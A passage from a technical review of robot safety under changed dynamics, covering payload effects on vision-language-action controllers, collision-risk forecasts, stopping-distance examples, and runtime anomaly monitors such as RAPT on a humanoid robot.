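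*Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) derived its impulse limits from tests in which the experimenters steered a robot into a plastic cup and a tea box until each was substantially damaged. The limits on impulse, which is force multiplied by time, were 4.8 newton-seconds for the peak force and 20.8 for the net force. Limits derived this way are easier to defend than round numbers, but they apply only to objects about as fragile as those two.

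Objects that are lighter than expected can also cause problems. Park, Bronars and Agrawal (2026), in *When Robots Outweigh Objects*, observe that a small bump from a heavy arm can knock a light object out of place. In their simulations, controllers trained by imitation were more reliable when a lighter robot handled a heavier object, and heavier robots needed more demonstrations to reach the same performance.

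### Objects that stick out further than assumed

A held object effectively becomes part of the arm, so earlier methods described in *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) include it in the collision check. The check can miss a collision if it uses the wrong dimensions for the object. Suppose a controller keeps the fingertips 10 centimetres away from everything, which was enough for the short tools in its training. A ladle that extends 25 centimetres beyond the fingertips can then hit a person while the hand keeps that distance. A speed limit on the hand may not help either. If the wrist turns at 2 radians per second, the end of the ladle moves at half a metre per second even when the hand stays in place.

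Experiments that vary object geometry reveal much more about task success than about collisions. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) varies the size of the held object and of the object that receives it, and lists these changes separately from changes of colour and wording. In *Embracing Bulky Objects with Humanoid Robots* (2025), a simulated humanoid trained on a single size of cylinder also carried boxes and spheres. It always failed without a software module that represents the object's shape. With the module, it succeeded every time at the standard 3 kilograms, but at 7 kilograms success fell to 93% for cylinders and 80% for boxes. Success meant that the object's centre of mass stayed within 10 centimetres of its target and neither the object nor the robot fell, so a run in which the object hit something on the way could still count as a success.

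### Errors that grow between images

The more actions an arm executes between images, the further an error can grow. The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) controller that Pang and colleagues started from predicts 100 actions and executes ten before it plans again. Three of the vision-language-action models in Xu (2026), *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, execute 50, which takes 3.3 seconds at 15 actions a second.

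If an unexpected load adds 1 millimetre of error with every action, the hand is 1 centimetre off after ten actions and 5 centimetres off after 50. The error grows faster when the physics magnifies it, as with a bottle that has begun to tip. If each action enlarges the existing error by 10% and then adds another millimetre, the error is 1.6 centimetres after ten actions. It would exceed a metre after 50, but the bottle would fall over long before then.

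Very short chunks of actions are not necessarily safer. Pang and colleagues note that chunks make motion smoother and can reduce the build-up of errors, because the network makes fewer separate decisions. This helps with the network's random mistakes, but not with an object whose weight differs from training, because the wrong weight shifts every action in the chunk in the same direction.

A new image helps only if the network has learned what to do in the situation it shows. People who record demonstrations seldom let the hand sag 6 centimetres, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a sag. The network then has to extrapolate, and its next action may take the arm even further from anything in the data. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ross and colleagues (2011) on how such failures compound.

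In a simplified model, each action has a 0.1% chance of taking the arm out of familiar states, and the arm never returns. In a 20-second task of 300 actions, the arm leaves familiar states in 26% of attempts and spends an average of 41 actions per attempt outside them. Doubling the length of the task more than triples that average, to about 149. If the arm could always recover within one action, the average for the shorter task would be only 0.3. An unexpected load is worse because it disturbs every action instead of one in a thousand.

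### Do current models adjust to weight?

Xu tested this in simulation by making containers heavier, as if they had been filled, without changing their shape. A milk carton's mass rose from 32 to 309 grams, which raises the force required per finger from 0.3 to 3 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.5. Six vision-language-action models attempted 23 tasks, 20 times in each condition. In 13 tasks the container was opaque and only the instruction indicated that it was full. In the other ten, coffee or soup was visible in the camera images.

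With opaque containers, the success rate of the worst-affected model, SmolVLA, fell from 71% to 12%. The added weight explains little of this drop, because rewording the object's name while keeping the object light lowered success nearly as much, and adding the mass lowered it by at most 8 more percentage points in any model. With visible contents, the success rate of a model called π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74%. The instruction stayed the same in this test, but the image changed along with the mass, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

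For most models, the first ten commands after the grasp differed no more between light and heavy objects than between repeated runs with the same object. SmolVLA lifted more slowly whenever the wording of the instruction changed, even when the new wording called the container empty. Two other models lifted faster when the contents were visible. People lift heavy objects more slowly, and a faster start increases the grip force that a heavy object needs. A model that still succeeds with a full carton may therefore have made no adjustment for weight, and succeeded only because 300 grams was too little to make its usual motion fail.

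*PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a real arm that had to throw three cubes into a basket beyond its reach. The cubes looked identical, so the models could not use appearance to tell them apart. One cube was uniform, one had a metal insert near a corner, and one was hollow and was thrown with slippery tape on the gripper's fingers. Each model trained on 300 demonstrations per cube and then made 50 attempts with each cube.

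| Model | Uniform cube | Off-centre cube | Light cube, slippery fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (cameras, no force sensor) | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| ForceVLA (cameras and a wrist force sensor) | 58% | 56% | 40% |

The third cube slipped during throws, although it was the lightest. Its low weight also made its flight more sensitive to the release speed, so the drop in success rate from 58% to 40% does not measure the effect of friction alone. With 50 attempts per cube, the drop could also be partly chance. The off-centre weight made no clear difference. The force sensor probably helped, since it responds to a cube's weight once the arm lifts it, but the two models also differ in other ways. All three cubes were in the training data, so the success rate could well be lower with an unfamiliar cube.

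A throw that misses the basket could hit someone, but Vo and colleagues' scores do not record where the missed cubes landed, and Xu's success rates have the same limitation. Kim and colleagues argue that robustness results count as safety evidence only when they are tied to a reduction in hazards, which neither study measures.

Success drops much further in some tests that leave the dynamics unchanged. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position among the most damaging. These are serious weaknesses, but the tests don't measure the effects of mass or friction. Tests that vary the dynamics along with other conditions are harder to interpret. When Vo and colleagues switched off all random variation in their simulator, ForceVLA's average success rose from 3% to 35%, but this removed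 changes in camera position and object placement as well as in mass and friction. Success rates can also miss changes in motion, since *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that models that still succeeded with altered inputs did not necessarily move in the same way as before.

### Checking a plan against several possible objects

If a controller does not adjust to an object's weight, separate software can test whether its planned motion would work for the weights the object might have. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, using an ACT controller and two simulated arms. One arm lifted a box and handed it to the other. The box's mass and its friction against the grippers were uncertain.

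The filter simulates the whole motion once, using best guesses of 0.25 kilograms for the box's mass and 0.5 for the friction coefficient. At each moment it calculates how much of the available friction the grip is using and how close the motors are to their torque limits. A value of 1 means the box is about to slip or a motor has reached its limit. The filter then takes the riskiest moment for each measure and simulates a single time step from there with 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. It averages the results, giving likelier combinations more weight, and rejects the plan if either average reaches 0.75. This takes far less computing than simulating the full motion for every combination.

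The plan scored 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for motor load, so the filter rejected it. Johansson and colleagues then substituted a narrower range of masses and frictions, as if the robot had probed the box, though it had not. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, partly because the uncertainty was smaller and partly because the new best guess described an easier box, weighing 0.2 kilograms with a friction coefficient of 0.8, which needs half the finger force according to the grip formula.

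A more basic weakness is the averaging, which can let a plan pass despite a high chance of slipping. If a box has a 40% chance of slipping, with a value of 1, and a 60% chance of a comfortable 0.3, the average is 0.58 and the plan passes. A limit on the probability of slipping would reject it. The printed formula for the motor measure also uses the least loaded motor, while the text describes the most loaded one. Anyone who copies the method should use the most loaded motor, or one overloaded motor could go unnoticed.

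Each single-step test also starts from the position that the best-guess box would have reached, but a much heavier box would already have pulled the arms off course by then. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest simulating the full motion for several different boxes, which would take more computation. Their desktop computer ran the simulation at 1.8 times real speed, so simulating a ten-second motion once would delay the arm's start by five to six seconds. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, and they had no fallback controller for when the filter rejected a plan.

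## Forecasting a near-collision from observations

A check that runs before the motion starts cannot account for a person who later steps into the robot's way. While it moves, the robot needs a *risk forecast*, which estimates from the observations so far how likely or how close a safety violation is within a stated time. Building one takes five steps:

1. Choose the event, the margin and the time horizon, for example "clearance to a person falls below 0.5 metres within one second".
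2. Choose the observations, such as distances, speeds, camera images or the controller's proposed action.
3. Compute the forecast, either with a formula or with a network that has learned from past runs.
4. Check the forecasts against what actually happened.
5. Compare the *lead time*, the time between a warning and the failure it warns of, with the time the robot needs to act.

The forecast horizon must be at least as long as the time the robot needs to act. If a robot needs 0.8 seconds of warning, a 0.5-second horizon is too short. A much longer horizon causes false alarms, because a person 6 metres away can change direction several times before a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second arrives.

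### Time to collision and closest approach

*Time to collision* is the time left until contact if nobody changes speed or direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

This suits a robot heading straight at someone. When paths cross at an angle, the *closest point of approach* is more informative. Let p be the person's position relative to the robot, and v the person's velocity relative to the robot. If v stays constant, the time until the two are closest, and their distance at that moment, are

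t* = −(p · v) / |v|²

d* = |p + t* v|

A negative t* means that they are already moving apart.

Suppose a robot drives straight ahead at 1.5 metres per second, and a person stands 2 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to the side. They are closest at t* = 1.33 seconds, when the distance between their centres is d* = 0.8 metres. If each has a radius of 0.25 metres, the clearance is 0.3 metres, which is a near-collision under a 0.5-metre margin. If the person instead walks towards the robot's path at 0.6 metres per second, t* is still 1.33 seconds but d* is zero, and the robot hits them. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a good estimate of the person's sideways speed.

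Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, combine the two quantities into one score for a flying drone:

risk = e^(−α t*) × (1 − d*/r)² if d* is less than r, and zero otherwise

Here r is the sum of the two radii and a safety buffer, and α sets how quickly the score falls for more distant threats. With a half-metre buffer, r is 1 metre in the example, so the robot's score when it passes the standing person is only 4% of its score on the collision course. The score ranks threats but is not a probability. Mei and colleagues calculate it from exact positions in a simulator, then train the drone's network to predict it from the 15 most recent depth images.

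All these formulas assume constant velocity, and none of them contains the robot's mass, its grip on the floor or its braking force.

### Equal times to collision, different outcomes

A robot closes on a person at 1.5 metres per second from 0.70 metres away. It reacts after 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

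which comes to 0.225 + 0.375 = 0.60 metres. Now the robot carries a load that adds half its mass again, and its motors supply the same braking force. It can only brake at 2 metres per second squared.

| | Normal mass | Half as much mass again |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Stopping distance | 0.60 m | 0.79 m |
| Time to collision at 0.70 m | 0.47 s | 0.47 s |
| Time to collision needed to stop | 0.40 s | 0.53 s |
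| Outcome | Stops 10 cm short | Hits at about 0.6 m/s |

Time to collision is the same with and without the load, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The fourth row gives the shortest lead time with which the robot can avoid contact, which is the reaction time plus speed / (2 × deceleration). If an engineer tuned an alarm to 0.40 seconds on the unloaded robot, the loaded robot would hit people after every such alarm at this speed. Keeping the half-metre margin as well requires 0.73 seconds of warning without the load and 0.86 seconds with it.

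Extra mass lengthens the stopping distance only when the motors limit braking. On a slippery floor, friction limits braking whatever the robot weighs, and with a friction coefficient of 0.2 both robots would need about 0.80 metres to stop.

A better forecast for this situation is the spare distance, which is the gap minus the stopping distance. It is +0.10 metres for the unloaded robot and −0.09 metres for the loaded one. Calculating it requires an up-to-date value for the deceleration, which the robot can get from its recent stops or from a controller that infers hidden parameters as it runs.

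### What the robot has to observe

A robot cannot determine an obstacle's speed from a single distance reading, and it can learn little about sideways motion from a few sparse readings. *OmniRisk* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on a drone that dodges flying obstacles. In simulation, a version that received only distances collided with a moving obstacle in 47% of trials. Marking which readings came from moving objects reduced this to 37%, and adding the objects' velocities reduced it to 4%. The difference was largest for obstacles crossing from the side, where the success rate rose from 22% with distances alone to 92% with velocities.

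The drone's network scores 36 candidate flight paths by predicted risk. During training, the simulator computes the correct score for each path by adding up the danger from each obstacle along it. The danger extends further along the obstacle's direction of travel than to its sides, rises when the obstacle approaches and fades when it recedes. He and colleagues then removed these features one at a time. They also measured the AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect.

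| Training signal | Collisions with moving obstacles | AUC for future collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4% | 0.946 |
| Danger extends equally in all directions | 18% | 0.814 |
| No prediction of future positions | 28% | 0.735 |
| No distinction between approaching and receding | 34% | 0.648 |
| No training signal for moving obstacles | 42% | 0.612 |

Surprisingly, ignoring the direction of motion was worse than ignoring the future altogether. He et al. say this happened because the drone kept evading obstacles that had already passed.

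On real hardware, the drone dodged thrown objects in 82% to 94% of trials, depending on the object and the location, with 50 trials for each combination. It did worst with a foam basketball, which reflects the drone's laser weakly, so the tracking software confirmed the ball late and sometimes lost it. At the highest closing speed tested, 15 metres per second, an object covers 75 centimetres in the 50 milliseconds allotted to the planner. Detecting and tracking the object take additional time.

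These tests provide good evidence about forecasting how obstacles move. But He and colleagues did not change the drone's mass or thrust, so the tests provide little evidence about a robot whose own dynamics have shifted.

### Forecasts learned from outcomes

A network can also learn which observations tend to precede a collision. Allen, Xiao and Rus (2023), in *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems*, did this for a simulated car-like robot. From each starting state, they tried 32 random two-second manoeuvres, then 32 more from the end of each, and estimated the chance of a crash. They then trained a small network to predict that chance from the robot's observations, including 12 distance readings.

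The network took over from a reckless driver when the risk was high. It had 5 to 15% fewer collisions than two methods with stronger mathematical guarantees, even though those methods received the positions of all obstacles. It did better because the simulated car kept moving while each method computed the risk, and the network was 20 to 100 times faster.

Under Allen and colleagues' definition, the risk depends on the state, the obstacles, the dynamics and the way the robot is driven. If the robot picks up a load, its dynamics change and so does the risk, but the distance readings and the network's output stay the same. The output also estimates the risk under random driving, so an output of 30% does not mean that the robot's actual controller will crash 30% of the time.

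Arms add another difficulty, because an arm holding a cup may be about to lift it or to push it into the table, and its current position doesn't show which. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore make the forecast depend on the proposed action. They first train a detector that scores the current camera images for signs of failure. A second network takes the current image features and the next few proposed actions, and predicts the features that will follow. The detector scores these predicted features before the arm moves. An alarm sounds if either score exceeds its threshold, which they set using successful runs.

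Every moment of a successful run gets a training label of 0, and the label in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Nobody has to mark when the run went wrong, but the label halfway through a failed run is 0.5 whether or not the mistake has happened yet, so the score should not be read as a probability.

In simulated household tasks with a vision-language-action model called OpenVLA, ReAP caught about 81% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 27% of successful runs, going by the published averages. The detector alone, without a forecast of the action's effect, caught about 70% of failures and raised fewer false alarms. With another model, π0, ReAP caught about 78% of failures and raised false alarms in under 5% of successful runs. An existing classifier, SAFE-MLP, caught more of π0's failures, about 84%, but raised false alarms in about 11% of successful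 runs.

Liu and colleagues measure how early an alarm comes as a fraction of the whole run. In the failures detected with OpenVLA, the first alarm came on average about a sixth of the way through. This could mean that the monitor detects a difficult scene long before anything slips, which is useful but differs from forecasting a particular accident. A deployer would still need to know how many seconds before a drop or collision the alarm comes.

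An unexpected weight would probably make the action forecast wrong. The network has learned how a lifting command changes the image for the objects in its training data. If a full carton looks like an empty one, the network makes the same prediction for both when given the same command. Only the detector can respond to the difference, and only after the arm visibly sags.

### How much time a warning leaves

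Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use a learned *safety value*, which estimates the smallest safety margin that the robot will have from now until the end of the task. The training target follows a simple recursion:

value now = the smaller of (margin now) and (γ × value at the next step)

with γ set to 0.99. If the margins over the next three steps are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, the value is already about −0.2 at the first step, even though the current margin looks comfortable. A negative value triggers a correction to the action.

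The margin combines three measures: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. It measures how close the robot is to failing the task and does not include distance to a person. For each task, Ahmed and Begum trained the value on about 500 runs in a visual reconstruction of the workspace, and about 40% of those runs failed. On a real Franka arm, the controller then succeeded in all 50 runs of both tasks. The comparison figures are less certain because one of them, a 25% success rate without the monitor, is impossible with exactly 50 runs.

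Ahmed and Begum state on the project page that the system detects unsafe states an average of 23 milliseconds before failure. The arm's controller issues a command every 50 milliseconds, so a typical warning would come less than half a control step before the failure. The camera image also arrives 43 milliseconds late, and the three measures update only every 100 milliseconds.

A robot can do very little in 23 milliseconds. A motor loop running at 1,000 Hz completes 23 cycles in that time, enough to begin cutting torque or tightening the fingers if the alarm reaches the motors directly. The robot in the stopping example takes 150 milliseconds to react, so at 1.5 metres per second it would travel another 3.5 centimetres and hit at full speed before starting to brake.

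However, the paper also gives a lead time of 8.2 control steps, or 410 milliseconds, in a separate analysis. That would be just enough for the unloaded robot in the stopping example, which needs 400 milliseconds, but too little for the loaded one, which needs 525. The longer lead time makes the successful recoveries on the real arm easier to explain. A table on the project page lists the 23-millisecond figure simply as "latency", so that figure may partly reflect some other delay. Anyone relying on this monitor should measure both the average lead time and the shortest warnings on their own robot, since an average of 410 milliseconds can include many warnings that come too late.

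### Model uncertainty is a poor substitute for distance

Some robots plan with a learned model of their dynamics, and engineers often treat the model's uncertainty as a sign of danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether this works. A simulated robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a laser scanner with 32 beams. At each step its planner generated 50 possible action sequences, predicted where each would lead, and chose the one with the lowest cost:

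cost = distance left to the goal + λ × risk

Wang kept the model and the planner the same and changed only the risk term. The uncertainty signal measured how much several predictions of the same motion disagreed. The distance signal was the shortest predicted distance to an obstacle along the path. The time signal was the number of steps before the predicted distance fell below 0.4 metres. The last signal came from a small network trained on about 50,000 examples labelled by whether a collision followed. Each condition had 200 runs with the same set of obstacle layouts.

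| Risk signal | Collisions, λ = 0 | Collisions, λ = 1 | Collisions, λ = 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Network trained on outcomes | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not given |
| Shortest distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

Penalising uncertainty raised collisions from 26% to 34%, while the other signals cut them to between 1% and 14%. Wang attributes the increase to the model being most uncertain in open areas with little training data. Uncertainty was low near obstacles that the robot had already detected, because they were fairly predictable. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore choose a narrow but familiar gap over open space.

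This workshop paper tests only one small simulated world, and the evidence for the rise from 26% to 34% is weaker than the evidence that the other signals help. Wang reports no significance test for the rise. If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference this large in either direction would appear by chance about 8% of the time. It is safer to conclude that the uncertainty penalty did not protect the robot and may have harmed it.

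The perfect AUC for distance is also less impressive than it looks, because the simulator declares a collision when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, so the shortest distance is almost the collision label itself. On a real robot, a glass door or a weakly reflecting ball would make the distance signal worse. According to the paper, the trained network's inputs are the robot's position, velocity and action, with no obstacle positions, even though the obstacles are in new random places in every run. It is hard to see how the network could reach an AUC of 0.97 from those inputs, so the description may be incomplete.

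Ahmed and Begum found a similar weakness in a different kind of uncertainty. They trained five copies of an arm controller and used disagreement between the copies as a warning. The warning's AUC was 0.525, close to chance, because the copies tended to output the same wrong action. Neither study changed the robot's mass or friction, so uncertainty may still help to detect unfamiliar dynamics, but it should not be used to forecast collisions until it has been tested against them.

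### When the true state is hidden

In the stopping example, the right forecast depends on a mass that the robot does not measure. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define what a monitor should output in such a case. Each possible true history has a risk, the probability of a violation within the chosen horizon. The *ideal monitor* averages these risks, weighting each history by how probable it is given the observations:

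ideal forecast = sum over histories of P(history | observations) × risk(history)

Suppose the observations leave an 80% chance that the robot is unloaded and will stop, and a 20% chance that it is loaded and will hit the person. The best possible forecast from those observations is a 0.2 probability of collision, even though a loaded robot is certain to hit the person.

A *cautious monitor* never outputs a lower risk estimate than the ideal monitor. If the engineers know only that the chance of a load is between 10% and 40%, they can make the monitor cautious by using 40%. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, it then raises an alarm where the ideal monitor would not. A monitor that always outputs 1 is also cautious, but it would stop the robot permanently, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one.

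One method learns a range for each probability in a model of the system, then forecasts risk using the values in those ranges that make it highest. In a simulated test with two moving robots, a monitor that used single best estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the method using ranges almost always overestimated it. In a similar test, the method using ranges took about 20 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 1.8 for the simpler monitor, which is fast enough when the robot has half a second to act.

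The learned monitor is guaranteed to approach the ideal one only if the model includes all the relevant state variables. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of them, the monitor that was meant to be cautious underestimated the risk in one benchmark, a version of the game Snakes and Ladders. A robot model with no variable for payload is incomplete in the same way, and wider ranges for its probabilities may not make up for the missing variable.

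### Checking the forecast after the dynamics change

A forecast is *calibrated* if violations occur as often as it predicts, for example in about 10% of the cases where it gives a risk of 10%. A dynamics shift can make a forecast miscalibrated without changing any observation. Suppose the range sensor in the stopping example reads 0.70 metres, with a typical error of 5 centimetres. The true gap is shorter than the unloaded robot's stopping distance in about 2% of such cases, so a calibrated forecast for that robot is 2%. The loaded robot needs 0.79 metres to stop and hits the person in about 96% of the same cases, but a network trained on the unloaded robot would still output 2%.

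The AUC might not reveal the effect of an added load. Shorter gaps are still more dangerous than longer ones, so the forecast can rank situations as well as before even when all its probabilities are far too low. Wang recommends rejecting signals with an AUC below 0.65 and continuing to track the AUC during operation. These checks would catch a useless signal but could miss an added load. Ahmed and Begum's safety value shows the same gap between ranking and calibration, with an AUC of 0.993 but an average calibration error of 0.37, which would be very large for a probability.

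Checking calibration requires runs on the altered robot, with a padded dummy in place of the person. The testers record the forecast at a fixed point in each run, group the runs by forecast, and compare each group's average forecast with the share of its runs that ended in a violation. They should do this separately for each load and floor, because forecasts that are too high for an empty robot and too low for a full one can look correct on average. A large error can be detected in a few runs. If the forecast is 2% and the robot hits the dummy in three of 20 runs, the forecast is almost certainly too low, since a true risk of 2% would produce that many hits less than 1% of the time. Confirming a low risk takes more runs, and even 60 without a hit show only that the risk is probably below 5%. Methods that set alarm thresholds from past errors, such as conformal prediction, also need new data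 from the altered robot.

Records from normal operation can be misleading, because a robot that brakes after an alarm usually prevents the event the alarm predicted. The log then contains an alarm and no collision, which looks like a false alarm. Testers therefore have to decide whether the forecast assumes the robot carries on or brakes, and test it under that assumption.

Routine stops are an easier way to check the forecasts and require no near-collisions. If the software predicts a stopping distance of 0.60 metres and the robot takes 0.79, the software's forecasts are too optimistic. The robot has to be moving reasonably fast when it starts braking, because from 0.5 metres per second the loaded and unloaded robots' stopping distances differ by only 2 centimetres. The log should therefore also record the deceleration.

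## Detecting that the robot has left its training conditions

A risk forecast learned on an unloaded robot can be badly wrong once the robot picks up a load, and the forecast itself does not indicate the error. A separate runtime monitor can check whether the robot still behaves as it did in training or is producing *out-of-distribution* data, meaning data unlike the training data.

A robot can be outside its training conditions without being in danger. It may walk well while carrying an unfamiliar but well-balanced parcel. A robot that walks into a person at its usual speed, however, produces familiar joint readings until contact. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, also distinguish novelty from failure. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) argues that a detector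 should ignore changes that don't hurt the robot's performance. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses unusual observations as only one of two signs of an approaching failure.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful definition for changed dynamics. It defines a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) as out-of-distribution if its probability on the real robot differs from its probability in training. A transition can therefore be out-of-distribution even when each state and action is ordinary on its own.

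### Which signals reveal changed dynamics

Recall the limb with twice the expected inertia, which reaches only 0.2 radians per second after a command that would bring the limb in training to 0.4. Both speeds were common in training. Four kinds of detector respond to this differently:

- **Prediction error.** A network predicts the next reading from the current reading and the command, and the detector compares the prediction with the measurement. The error here is 0.2 radians per second. If the usual error is about 0.02, this one is ten times too large.
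- **Unlikely sensor patterns.** The detector scores how unusual the readings are, without predicting what a command should do. It may miss the heavy limb until the extra weight pulls the joints into positions that were rare in training.
- **Disagreement among networks.** Several networks predict the next reading, and the spread of their predictions is the score. If they all predict 0.4, the score is zero even though the limb reached only 0.2.
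- **Range limits.** An alarm sounds when a reading leaves its normal range. This catches a broken sensor or an overextended joint, but 0.2 is well within range.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that disagreement is never checked against what happened next. This is another reason to be cautious about model uncertainty, which was a poor signal of collisions in Wang's tests.

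In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, Or (2026) measured how much range and smoothness checks miss. He altered recorded motions from a task in which a robot pushes an object across a table, for example by adding motor lag or pairing a motion with the wrong commands. Checks on the motion alone detected the alterations with an AUC of 0.592, little better than chance. Comparing each motion with its commands through a learned dynamics model raised the AUC to 0.972. The study replayed recorded data instead of running a robot, and its author was chief executive of a company, STATE16.

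Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, including a humanoid. These are some of their AUCs:

| Detector | Average of six environments | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, several networks (PEDM) | 0.917 | 0.981 |
| Prediction error, one network | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Disagreement among networks | 0.864 | 0.909 |
| Unlikely patterns, autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.939 |
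| Unlikely patterns, distance from the average reading | 0.827 | 0.959 |

Detectors based on prediction error do best on average, but on the humanoid, simply measuring how far a reading is from the average works as well as a single prediction network. This may be due to the choice of faults. Three of the four corrupted the recorded sensor readings, which a detector can notice without predicting anything, and in the fourth a motor stopped following commands. Mittag and colleagues also planned to imitate a change in mass, friction or motor strength by scaling the robot's motion, but they had to exclude this test on all three simulated walking and running bodies because the simulation became unstable. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well these detectors would notice a heavier payload.

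An earlier benchmark from the same group, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), did include such changes, on a simulated lunar lander. PEDM detected them best, but with a trade-off in response speed.

Mittag and colleagues' own detector averaged an AUC of 0.958, but they recommend a simpler version that uses only forward prediction error. Much of the gain seems to come from averaging the score over the last 20 steps. This alone raised the AUC by about 0.04 in tests with moderately severe faults. At 50 steps a second, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds, so a fall could be well under way before the average crosses a threshold.

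Their work also exposes a flaw in how people often test detectors. Scores can drift upwards during a normal run, so if testers compare the end of a faulty run with its beginning, drift alone can make a detector look good. One detector on the lunar lander had an AUC of 0.90 in this kind of comparison, but only 0.54 when the benchmark compared faulty and normal runs at the same moment. Testers should measure the detection delay and the false-alarm rate as well as the AUC, as *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) did in an early benchmark.

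*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) detects departures from training conditions using only the average reading over an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat larger detectors in standard simulated tests, with about one six-hundredth of the computation. Because it averages over a whole episode, it is better suited to reviewing logs than to preventing a fall.

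### RAPT on a real humanoid

The best hardware evidence for a walking robot comes from RAPT, a monitor that Munn and colleagues built for the Unitree G1.

The researchers first ran trained controllers in simulation and recorded the robot's body measurements during normal operation. The tasks were walking at a commanded speed, performing two dances, and throwing.

Next, they trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier readings forward in time. For each sensor channel, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe what a normal reading x should look like. The score of a channel is the negative log-likelihood of the actual reading:

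score = ½ log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

An error of 0.3 adds 4.5 to the score of a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.3, so noisy channels cause fewer false alarms. For walking, the network predicts each reading from the previous reading and command. For the other tasks, it compresses and reconstructs the readings, which worked better in the team's tests.

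The third step calibrated the alarm thresholds on the real robot, using three normal runs of one minute each. Each channel's threshold is the highest score in these runs plus five standard deviations. The average over all channels has a similar threshold, with three standard deviations.

During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any channel or the overall average exceeds its threshold. An optional range check can also raise an alarm. The network takes about 1.6 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond control cycle.

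Separate thresholds for each channel matter because a fault often affects only a few joints. With 100 channels, a jump of 50 in one knee's score would raise the average by only 0.5. In simulation, using the worst channel instead of the average improved detection more than any other design choice the team tested.

Calibrating the monitor on the real robot also has a drawback, because it defines the robot's condition that day as normal, even if a motor is already worn. Calibrating on simulated runs would make the worn motor detectable, but it would also cause alarms about harmless differences between the simulation and the real robot.

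Munn and colleagues made 78 runs on the G1, 15 normal and 63 abnormal. The abnormal runs included extra payload, pushes, collisions, motor failures, delays and sensor readings in the wrong order. The team later ran the other detectors on recordings of the same runs.

| Detector | Abnormal runs detected (of 63) | False alarms (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
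| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |

The advantage in detections is far too large to be chance. The 89% detection rate is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 95% and applies only to this mixture of faults. A deployer worried about heavy parcels can't assume that RAPT would catch 89% of them, because the total also includes software mistakes that may be much easier to detect.

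The false-alarm rate is very uncertain. One false alarm in 15 runs is a rate of 6.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 32%. The false alarm came during a ten-minute run, much longer than the calibration runs. Half of the longer runs took place the day after calibration, so there is little evidence about how well the thresholds work after weeks of wear.

In a stricter comparison in simulation, with thresholds that gave false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes, RAPT with the range check caught about 72% of abnormal episodes, compared with 38% for the best alternative. The range check made RAPT slightly worse at this setting because it added false alarms.

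Munn and colleagues describe RAPT as "a monitor rather than a formal safety guarantee". It detects departures from normal behaviour and triggers a prepared response, but it does not compute safe commands or prove that the robot will stay within any limit. They acknowledge that they tested a single humanoid over a short period, and that higher thresholds can delay detection or prevent it.

### Thresholds with a stated error rate

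RAPT's margins of five and three standard deviations are sensible rules of thumb, but they come with no particular false-alarm rate. *Split conformal prediction* provides one. It works as follows:

1. Train the detector, then record n further normal runs that played no part in the training.
2. Find the highest score in each of these runs.
3. Sort the n values from lowest to highest and set the threshold to the value in position k, where

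k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

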